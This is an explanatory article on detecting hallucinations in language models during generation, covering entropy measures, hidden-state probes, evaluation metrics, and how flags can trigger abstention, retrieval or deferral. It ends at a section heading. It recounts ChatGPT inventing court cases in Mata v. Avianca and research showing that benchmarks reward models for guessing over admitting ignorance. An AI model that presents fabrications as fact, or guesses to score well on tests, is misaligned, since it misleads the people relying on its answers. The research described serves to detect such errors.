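# Turning real-time error flags into abstention, retrieval or deferral in deployed AI systems

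## What is an error flag, and what can a system do with one?

An error flag is a signal that part of a language model's output is probably wrong. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and it sometimes states falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same tone as facts. A detector is any method that gives output a score meant to be higher when the output is wrong. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the detector raises a flag, and the software around the model can act on it. Some detectors score text while the model is still producing it, so the system can step in before the user reads the mistake.

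Court filings provide a well-documented example of these mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that do not exist, among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case appears in Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which collects court decisions about such invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, and the vendor Vaquill reported 2,184 on 10 October 2026.

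### Three responses to one flag

Suppose an assistant with a detector is drafting a similar brief. It has written "Courts have let such claims go forward, as in *Varghese v. China Southern*", and the detector's score for the case name passes the threshold. The system can now do one of three things.

The system can abstain, which means withholding all or part of the answer and telling the user so. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested the bluntest version in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. As soon as any part of the text scores too high, the system stops and replies with something like "I don't know". A gentler version would keep the legal argument, drop the citation and tell the user that it has no reliable decision to cite on this point.

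Triggered retrieval means searching documents only after an error flag, then answering with what the search found. Here the assistant would pause and search a case-law database. The search finds no decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but it may find others on the same question, in which case the model rewrites the sentence using one of them. The user notices a short delay and perhaps a link. If the search finds nothing useful, the system still has to decide whether to abstain.

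With deferral, the system passes the flagged case to a person or a stronger model. The user might get a slower answer from the stronger model, or a note that a law librarian will check the citation before the draft goes out.

Detectors also flag some true sentences. If *Varghese* had been a real decision, the abstaining system would have withheld a good citation, the retrieving system would have run an unnecessary search, and the deferring system would have wasted some of the librarian's time. A detector's false alarm rate therefore matters as well as how many errors it catches.

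### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These next-token probabilities add up to 1. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole passage:

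P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

When the draft reads "as in *Varghese v.*", the model might give "China" a probability of 0.2 and "Delta" 0.15, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest (the numbers are invented). Once the draft continues with "China Southern", "Airlines" might get 0.99, because those three words so often occur together. That probability measures how likely the text is to continue with "Airlines", and it would be just as high if no such lawsuit had ever taken place.

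Language models get some facts wrong more often than others for a statistical reason. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) analysed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Models learn spelling and grammar well because they follow recurring patterns. A birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears once or never, the model has little to go on except what birthdays in general look like. In a simplified setting, they prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models seldom get country capitals wrong,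 because the text repeats them many times. The names of obscure lawsuits are presumably closer to birthdays than to capitals.

Later training stages reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the way developers test models. Most of the popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that sometimes admits it doesn't know. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion when asked what "PGGB" stands for.

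In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong. A detector could flag those answers without knowing the right date, because they disagree. But a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it identically each time, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such consistent errors can escape detectors that rely on agreement between answers.

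### From a score to a flag

Detectors measure different things, but each assigns a number to some stretch of text. That stretch is the detector's unit, and it may be a token, an entity (a name, a date, a citation), a claim or a whole answer. Any figure about a detector is hard to interpret without knowing the unit. Obeso and colleagues built a detector that gives every token a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. An entity then takes the highest score among its tokens. In a legal passage they show, some of the high scores fall on whole phrases, including the fabricated detail "at his residence in San Diego". A long answer containing one such phrase is wrong even though almost all of its tokens are correct, so the error rate per token and the error rate per answer can differ greatly for the same text.

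Once there is a score, what happens next depends on two more quantities, the threshold and the base rate. The system's operator sets the threshold, and lowering it catches more errors but also flags more correct output. The base rate, written e, is the share of outputs that are wrong before the system acts on any flag. It depends on the model and on the questions people ask it. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Obeso and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. The base rate among attempted answers was therefore above 70%, far higher than most operators would accept in a product.

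### One table of 1,000 answers

A hypothetical system has given 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, so the base rate of errors is 20%. At the chosen threshold, a detector that scores whole answers flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues report similar rates for their best detectors on long texts, but they counted entities, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast for whole answers.

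| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of numbers in this table. In the last column, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate.

| Measure | Meaning | Here | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | share of wrong answers that the detector flags | 140 / 200 = 70% | t |
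| False positive rate (FPR) | share of correct answers that the detector flags | 80 / 800 = 10% | f |
| Flag precision | share of flagged answers that are really wrong | 140 / 220 ≈ 64% | et / (et + (1 − e)f) |
| Coverage | share of questions that the system still answers | 780 / 1,000 = 78% | 1 − et − (1 − e)f |
| Selective risk | error rate among the answers given | 60 / 780 ≈ 7.7% | e(1 − t) / coverage |
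| Undetected-error rate | share of all questions that get a wrong, unflagged answer | 60 / 1,000 = 6% | e(1 − t) |

A share e of all answers is wrong, and the detector flags a share t of those, so flagged wrong answers make up et = 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 of the total. The remaining share, 1 − e, is correct, and the detector flags a share f of those, so flagged correct answers make up (1 − e)f = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. In total, the detector flags 22% of answers.

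The true positive rate and flag precision are easy to confuse because they share a numerator, the 140 wrong answers that were flagged. The true positive rate divides that number by the 200 wrong answers, while flag precision divides it by the 220 flags. The librarian who has to work through the flags will care mostly about precision, because 80 of the 220, more than a third, are false alarms.

Selective risk and the undetected-error rate also share a numerator, the 60 errors that slip through. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call these silent failures and distinguish the two measures by their use. Selective risk, 7.7%, tells someone who has just received an answer how likely it is to be wrong. To judge the system as a whole, one needs the undetected-error rate, 6%, which the paper calls generalized risk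 and which is the share of all questions that end in a silent failure. A system could reduce this rate to zero by flagging everything, but it would then answer nothing, so neither number means much without the coverage.

Coverage and selective risk, as computed here, assume that the system abstains on every flag. Abstaining lowers the error rate among given answers from 20% to 7.7%, but it also withholds 80 correct answers. If the system retrieves or defers instead, the 220 flagged questions get a second attempt, and the result depends on how accurate that attempt is. The first attempt was right on 80 of them. A second attempt that is right on 150 cuts total errors from 200 to 130, while one that is right on only 60 raises them to 220, which leaves users worse off than having no detector. None of the three responses corrects the 60 unflagged errors.

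### Where the idea comes from

The option to reject a case is much older than language models. In 1957 Chow described a character-recognition system with one output channel for each character and another for rejection. Chow's later work showed that the system should decline whenever the expected loss from an error is higher than the loss from declining (recounted in Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). El-Yaniv and Wiener developed a general theory of the trade-off between risk and coverage for the idealised case in which a perfect classifier exists (2010, *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*). Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied the approach to deep networks (2017, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*). On ImageNet, a large image-labelling test, their method held the error rate to 2% with 99.9% probability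 while answering for almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top five. Researchers now use the broader name selective prediction. The classifiers in this early work chose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model produces open-ended text, so a system may have to decide whether to decline in the middle of a sentence.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

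The table of 1,000 answers describes a single threshold. As the threshold rises, t and f can only fall or stay the same. Plotting t against f for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing (f = 0, t = 0) to the corner where it flags everything (f = 1, t = 1). If a detector scores answers at random, its curve follows the diagonal between these corners. A better detector's curve bends towards the top left corner, where the detector would flag every error and no correct answers.

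The area under this curve is the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer at 0.9 outscores all three correct answers, and the one at 0.4 outscores two of them. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

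The curve gives the same result. With the threshold at 0.8, the detector flags half of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones. At 0.5, it flags half of the wrong answers and a third of the correct ones. At 0.35, it flags all of the wrong answers and a third of the correct ones. The area under the curve consists of a strip of width 1/3 and height 1/2 and a strip of width 2/3 and height 1, which add up to 5/6.

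The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave it unchanged, so a detector with an excellent AUROC may still give a score of 0.9 to answers that are wrong half the time. Calibration, the agreement between the stated probability of error and the observed frequency, is a separate property. The AUROC also does not depend on the base rate of errors. With ten copies of each correct answer, it would still be 5/6, but flag precision at a threshold of 0.35 would drop from two in three to one in six.

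The AUROC also doesn't determine what share of correct or invented entities a detector flags at a particular threshold. Obeso and colleagues compared two simple detectors on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.712 and 0.714. But when each threshold was set to flag 10% of the correct entities, token entropy flagged 30% of the invented ones and semantic entropy flagged 39%.

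## How do detectors flag errors while text is being written?

Detectors differ mainly in the information they use. Some use the next-token probabilities, which the model computes anyway. Others compare several answers to the same question, and a third group uses the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it writes. The type of information largely determines how early a detector can flag an error and whether an operator can use it on a model that another company hosts.

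### Token probability and entropy

The cheapest signal is the probability of the token that the model has just produced. Researchers often express it as perplexity. For the token tᵢ, which follows the question q and the earlier tokens t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, the perplexity is

PPLᵢ = exp(−log p(tᵢ | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)) = 1 / p(tᵢ | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model writing *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* gives "China" a probability of 0.2 (a perplexity of 5) and "Airlines" a probability of 0.99 (a perplexity of about 1.01). If the detector scores a name by its highest-perplexity token, one surprising token is enough to flag the whole name.

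Perplexity depends only on the token that the software picked. Entropy takes in every token v in the vocabulary:

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) log p(v | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. If the software picked one of those three unlikely tokens, the perplexity would rise to 100 while the entropy stayed at 0.17.

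Neither number measures whether a statement is true. "Airlines" has a perplexity close to 1 even though the case is invented. After "The court agreed, and", entropy is high because dozens of continuations are acceptable, even though nothing is wrong. Obeso and colleagues found that both signals work much better on short answers than on long ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, but only 0.71 on LongFact, whose prompts call for long factual answers. This is probably because most of the uncertainty in a short answer concerns the fact itself, while in a long answer it also reflects choices of wording.

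### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is an attempt to take the wording out. The system asks the model the same question k times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. If |c| is the number of answers in group c, then

p(c) = |c| / k

H_SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over all groups

Suppose a model answers a question about a birthday ten times. Six answers give 7 March, three give 15 June and one gives 1 January. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so "7 March" and "the seventh of March" count as the same answer. The entropy over the three groups is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and log 10 ≈ 2.30 if they all differed.

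Grouping the answers also takes computation. Obeso and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether the two answers in each pair implied each other, and ten answers make 45 pairs. For long texts, they cut the text off just before each entity and sampled ten short continuations from that point, so a page with 40 entities would need 400 continuations. Their labels also showed where each entity began, which a live system would have to detect.

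*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) compares how many tokens each method uses. On questions about medical records, with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, semantic entropy needed about 430 tokens per question, against 43 for a single answer. It still detected errors less well than the paper's own score, which uses one answer and the raw numbers behind the next-token probabilities. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.667, against 0.770 for the paper's score. On news questions, semantic entropy was slightly better, at 0.761 against 0.750.

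Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats in every sample, because the score is zero when all the samples fall into one meaning group. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found that the share of wrongly answered questions with only one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on synthetic financial texts full of similar names and figures, where standard semantic entropy could flag almost none of the errors. Token probabilities help with some of these errors, but not when the model gives the wrong answer a high probability.

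### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes a token, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama-3.3-70B the list has 8,192 entries and there are 80 layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

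pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i at one chosen layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Obeso and colleagues use layer 76 of 80, 95% of the way through the model. The model already computes these hidden states to write its answer, so the probe adds only one multiplication per entry of hᵢ and doesn't require the model to generate a second answer.

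Interpretability research cited by Obeso and colleagues gives some reason to expect hidden states to carry this information. It found directions in the hidden states that correspond to whether a model has knowledge of an entity. Changing the states along those directions affects whether the model answers or declines.

### Labels from a model with web search

Training a probe requires many tokens, each labelled as belonging to an error or not. Long answers are difficult to label because they mix true and false details. Fact-checking pipelines usually rewrite the text as separate claims and verify each one, but the rewritten claims no longer line up with the original tokens. Obeso and colleagues labelled entities instead, because a name or a date has a clear first and last token.

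The researchers started from the 2,280 prompts of LongFact and wrote about ten times as many new ones, called LongFact++, covering biographies, research with citations, famous court cases and specialised topics. Five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinations, so an obscure but true detail may count as an error. The training set for the main results had about 22,000 long answers, which cost about $0.70 each to label, or roughly $15,000 in total. It also had 3,000 short trivia answers that needed no search.

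### The span-max loss

A label covers a whole entity, but the error may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. If training pushed every token in the phrase towards a high score, the probe would also learn to flag "born in".

The remedy is a loss with two parts (a loss is the number that training tries to make small). Both parts use binary cross-entropy, written BCE, which is −log p if the label is "wrong" and −log(1 − p) if it is "correct". The first part compares each token's score pᵢ with its label yᵢ. The second compares only the highest score in each entity s with the entity's label yₛ:

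L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

Suppose the probe gives three tokens of a false entity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token-by-token losses are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, for a total of about 4.0, so training would strongly raise the first two scores. The span-max loss is only 0.11, because one high score in the span is enough. If the entity were true, the same scores would give a span-max loss of 2.30, and training would lower the 0.9.

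During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. Every token contributes at first, which keeps learning stable, and later the probe can focus on the most informative token. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens in a long answer fall outside entities and would otherwise dominate the total.

### The LoRA variant and the results

A linear probe can use only information that is already easy to read from the hidden states. The stronger variant also adjusts the model itself with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each large weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 would train about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million. Obeso and colleagues placed these adapters in the layers before the probe and trained both together, so that the hidden states became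 more informative about errors.

These AUROCs are for Llama-3.3-70B. Neither HealthBench, a set of medical questions, nor MATH, a set of mathematics problems, was in the training data.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH | LongFact recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 39% |
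| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 72% |

Detectors are scored on each entity in LongFact and HealthBench, on the single answer entity in TriviaQA, and on the whole solution in MATH. The TriviaQA scores also come from a filtered set of clear-cut questions, so they don't show that detecting errors in short answers is nearly solved.

The probes do far better than the three uncertainty measures on long texts, and the linear version achieves most of the gain. On the medical questions, the probes scored as well as on LongFact while all three uncertainty measures got worse, so the probes had not simply memorised which LongFact topics tend to produce errors. The best probe misses more than a quarter of the invented entities even at a threshold where it wrongly flags one in ten of the true ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable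 for production.

In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long texts than probes trained on long texts, and adding more trivia answers did not close the gap. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long texts scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia. Trivia answers are cheaper to label because the correct answers are already known, but these results suggest that they can't fully replace labelled long texts.

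### How the adapters change the model's writing

A linear probe leaves the model's text exactly as it was. LoRA adapters sit in the same layers that produce the text, so training them to detect errors can also change what the model writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty:

L_total = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_reg

L_reg is the model's ordinary next-token prediction loss in one version and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the other, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Both versions were tested on Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model's answer over the original's, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

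| Version | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The third row matters most for interpreting the headline results because most of the experiments used that setting by default. A product built that way would detect errors well but write noticeably worse answers. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty, which avoids this damage and lowers AUROC by only 0.004. They published these measurements only for the 8B model, so it is not yet known whether the tradeoff is as favorable for the 70B model. An operator could also let the original model write and run the adapted copy beside it as a monitor, but this would require a second pass through a model of the same size.

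Some lightly regularised versions became more cautious. In one example, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B listed studies on collagen for arthritis and then, when it reached the references, wrote that it could not find them. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that training a model to detect errors can also change what it writes.

### Reading another model's text

A probe can check text written by one model using the hidden states of a second model that is given the finished text. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of their five models and ran it on the others' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what each probe achieved on its own model's text. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on labelled answers from its own model.

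The probes seem to detect something more general than one model's internal signs of uncertainty. Consistent with this, probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and every probe did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state true facts that a small detector model has not learned and so cannot recognise as true. If so, the hardest case is using a small open model to check a leading closed one.

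In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token at which an error begins. They report that a second model can match or beat the generator at this, even when the second model is smaller. However, the generators they used had between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence on whether a small model could check a frontier one.

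### How early a flag can go up

A probe like that of Obeso and colleagues scores a token just after the software has picked it, because the token's hidden state doesn't exist until the model has processed it. If the software delays displaying the last few words, the user need never see a flagged one. *Weakly Supervised Distillation* (2026) notes that the hidden state used to choose a token exists before the token is picked, so a probe could act one step sooner, though without information about which token will be picked.

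Some detectors can flag errors much earlier than that. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector on partial answers from Qwen2.5-7B to difficult multiple-choice questions. Using the full answer instead of its first 5% raised the AUROC by only 0.049. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to predict uncertainty from the question alone. On the news questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.717 for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 0.750 for their method that uses most of the answer.

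A detector that predicts errors nearly as well before the answer is written as afterward is presumably responding to how hard the question is. It can still be useful for tasks such as passing hard questions to a stronger model before the first model starts writing. But it can't identify which name or date in a long answer is wrong, so an operator who wants to remove a single citation needs a detector that works at the level of tokens or entities.

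### Errors that entity flags miss

The legal assistant might cite a real decision, with the right parties, court and year, for a rule that the judges rejected. The probe would have no invented name to flag, because the error is in the claim that the decision supports the rule.

The labels of Obeso and colleagues cover some errors of this kind. They instructed Claude to check that each entity was both real and correct in its sentence, so a real year attached to the wrong event counts as an error. When no single entity was at fault, Claude sometimes marked a whole clause, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". But the median label was only five tokens long, and the researchers name false relations as the main gap in their method. They also did not train the probes to find faulty reasoning or contradictions with a user-supplied document, though the good results on MATH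 suggest that the probes respond to some reasoning errors anyway.

*Enoki* (2026) extracts facts from the text, verifies each one, and maps the results to the words that expressed it. Its best version reached an AUROC of 0.797 on HalluEntity, a set of biographies by GPT-3.5 whose labels cover predicates and phrases as well as names. Prompting GPT-5.2 to find the errors reached 0.776. Verifying facts one by one takes extra model calls, so this approach lacks much of the speed that makes probes attractive.

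### Newer detectors for single tokens

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, a separate model of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for detecting reasoning errors. TokenHD takes a question and an answer as text and scores every answer token. It needs no access to the model that wrote the answer.

Four models each marked the faulty passages in mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini to provide training data. Some models did this better than others, so the researchers learned a weight for each and combined their marks into one score per token. Because faulty tokens are rare, the researchers gave them extra weight in the loss, much as Obeso and colleagues did. The 8B version reached AUROCs between 0.874 and 0.900 on four mathematics benchmarks, 0.04 to 0.09 above the best of the four models on each.

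Those figures are close to the LoRA probe's 0.90 but measure something different. Min and colleagues computed them only on tokens from solutions already known to contain errors, so they show how well TokenHD finds the faulty passage in a bad solution and don't count false alarms in good ones. In a separate test of those false alarms, the 8B version, at a threshold of 0.5, left unflagged about 98.7% of the tokens in correct solutions to the Math-500 benchmark.

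TokenHD also depends heavily on its training data. On Math-500, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 65 out of 100 for solutions by GPT-4o-mini but 41 for those by Gemini-2.0-Flash. Its score on a set of programming problems rose from 49 to 74 after the researchers added code to the training data. An operator using it on a newer model will probably need to label some of that model's output first.

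Gupta and Buscaldi's results show that a probe can have a high AUROC for single tokens but low precision and recall. In their test with SmolLM2, a 1.7B model, only 2.4% of the tokens marked the start of an error. Their simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.900 at finding these tokens, but at the chosen threshold about two out of three flags were false alarms (precision 0.32) and it missed most of the errors (recall 0.39). A network that also uses later tokens raised the precision to 0.54 but found fewer of the errors, and it can't flag an error as the model writes it because it has to wait for those tokens.

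*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that hidden-state probes score lower at locating each wrong token than at judging a whole response. Its detector combines token probabilities with features of the text and a check on whether one passage implies another.

### Models behind an API

Application programming interfaces (APIs) for closed models return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states, so customers can't use a probe inside the model and can't always compute perplexity or entropy. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the GPT-5 series' error message that reasoning models don't support token probabilities. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that those two models do return them with reasoning switched off, but not when the customer also asks for output in a fixed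 format. These are users' reports about older models, and the rules may have changed since.

Pawar and colleagues tested detection methods on GPT-5.4, among other models. GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but not of the alternatives, which is enough to calculate perplexity but not entropy. They sampled at least ten answers to each question and compared thirteen methods on seven datasets, none with more than 200 questions. Standard semantic entropy did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. The best method on each dataset reached between 0.67 and 0.81, but these scores are inflated because the best method was picked after the results were known, and no method came first on more than three datasets. One of the better methods measured how much the average token probability varied across the sampled answers.

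*HALT* (2026) avoids repeated sampling by treating the token probabilities of a single answer as a time series and training a small network to recognise patterns associated with errors. It gives one verdict for the whole answer and doesn't mark which part is wrong.

*OpenHalDet* (2026) lists two options for APIs that return only text: asking the model how confident it is, or comparing several answers. Asking the model takes little compute but works badly on long texts. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether particular sentences in the models' own answers contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia, and between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models for this task barely helped.

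The other way around the problem is to use a second model, as in the transfer experiments. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) applies this approach to systems that answer from retrieved documents. An open model reads the documents, the question and the finished answer, and a linear probe on the average of its hidden states estimates whether any part of the answer is unsupported by the documents. On RAGTruth, a benchmark with answers from six models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the size of the open model. Asking the same open models directly gave an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728. The hidden states evidently contain information that is missing from the models' stated verdicts, which may be why asking worked so poorly for Obeso and colleagues.

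This probe gives one score per answer and compares the answer only with the supplied documents. It would catch *Varghese* if the assistant had been given real decisions to work from, but without them the probe has nothing to compare the name with.

### Time and access

Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, timed several detectors on the same hardware. An 8B model took 24.1 milliseconds per token on its own and 24.4 with a probe that reads all of its layers, which is more than a linear probe does. Semantic entropy with five samples took 120.5 milliseconds per token. A 300-token answer would therefore take 7.2 seconds with the model alone, 7.3 with the probe and 36 with semantic entropy. Running the samples in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

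Detectors fast and precise enough to flag a single name need access to the model's hidden states. A company that hosts its own model can read these at almost no extra cost. A customer of a closed model has to wait for the end of the answer, pay for extra samples, or run a second model.

| Detector | Unit | When the score arrives | Extra computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, entropy | token | with each token | almost none | token probabilities (for entropy, those of the alternatives too) |
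| Semantic entropy | answer or entity | after the extra samples | typically 5 to 10 generations, plus the grouping | text |
| Linear probe | token or entity | with each token | almost none | hidden states |
| LoRA probe | token or entity | with each token | little | hidden states and the ability to modify the model |
| TokenHD | token | after the answer | one pass through a model of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | text |
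| Probe of Rathmayr and colleagues | answer | after the answer | 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on an Nvidia A100 chip | text and source documents |

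## What refusal and error rates follow from a detector's AUROC?

The base rate of errors, e, and the detector's true and false positive rates, t and f, at the operator's chosen threshold determine how many questions a system refuses and how many wrong answers still reach its users. An AUROC of 0.90 isn't enough on its own to calculate either number. Researchers still rank detectors mainly by AUROC, and *OpenHalDet* uses it as the primary metric for comparing 16 detection methods. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, but they note that it doesn't by itself show how much accuracy a system gains by holding back its least certain outputs. Calculating refusal and error rates from an AUROC takes some algebra and an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

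### Refusals and errors at different base rates

Suppose a system gives one answer per question and refuses whenever the detector flags that answer. As in the table of 1,000 answers, its rates are then:

Refusal rate = et + (1 − e)f

Flag precision = et / [et + (1 − e)f]

Selective risk = e(1 − t) / [e(1 − t) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Share of correct answers lost = f

The best probe that Obeso and colleagues tested on long texts caught 72% of invented entities at a false positive rate of 10%. A detector of whole answers with the same rates (t = 0.72 and f = 0.10) would give the following results.

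| Base rate of errors | Refusal rate | Flag precision | Selective risk | False alarms per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.6% | 7% | 0.3% | 13.8 |
| 5% | 13.1% | 27% | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 22.4% | 64% | 7.2% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 41.0% | 88% | 23.7% | 0.1 |

Every row uses the same detector and threshold, and the system always withholds 10% of its correct answers. That seems reasonable at a base rate of 50%, because seven out of eight refusals prevent an error. At 1%, the system refuses almost 14 correct answers for each wrong one it stops. An operator therefore needs a realistic estimate of e, which can differ a lot between a benchmark and a product.

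The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning the probability of an error divided by the probability of a correct answer. A base rate of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Dividing the wrong share by the correct share, first among the given answers and then among the flagged ones, gives

odds of error among given answers = e / (1 − e) × (1 − t) / (1 − f)

odds of error among flagged answers = e / (1 − e) × t / f

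With t = 0.72 and f = 0.10, the first multiplier is 0.28 / 0.90 = 0.31 and the second is 0.72 / 0.10 = 7.2. This threshold therefore cuts the odds of error among the answers the system gives by a little over two thirds, whatever the base rate. The odds that a flagged answer is wrong are 7.2 times the odds for an answer picked at random. When errors are rare, those odds are still low, so most flags are false alarms.

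*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for a detector of hijacked AI agents, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its flags were correct.

### A normal model of the scores

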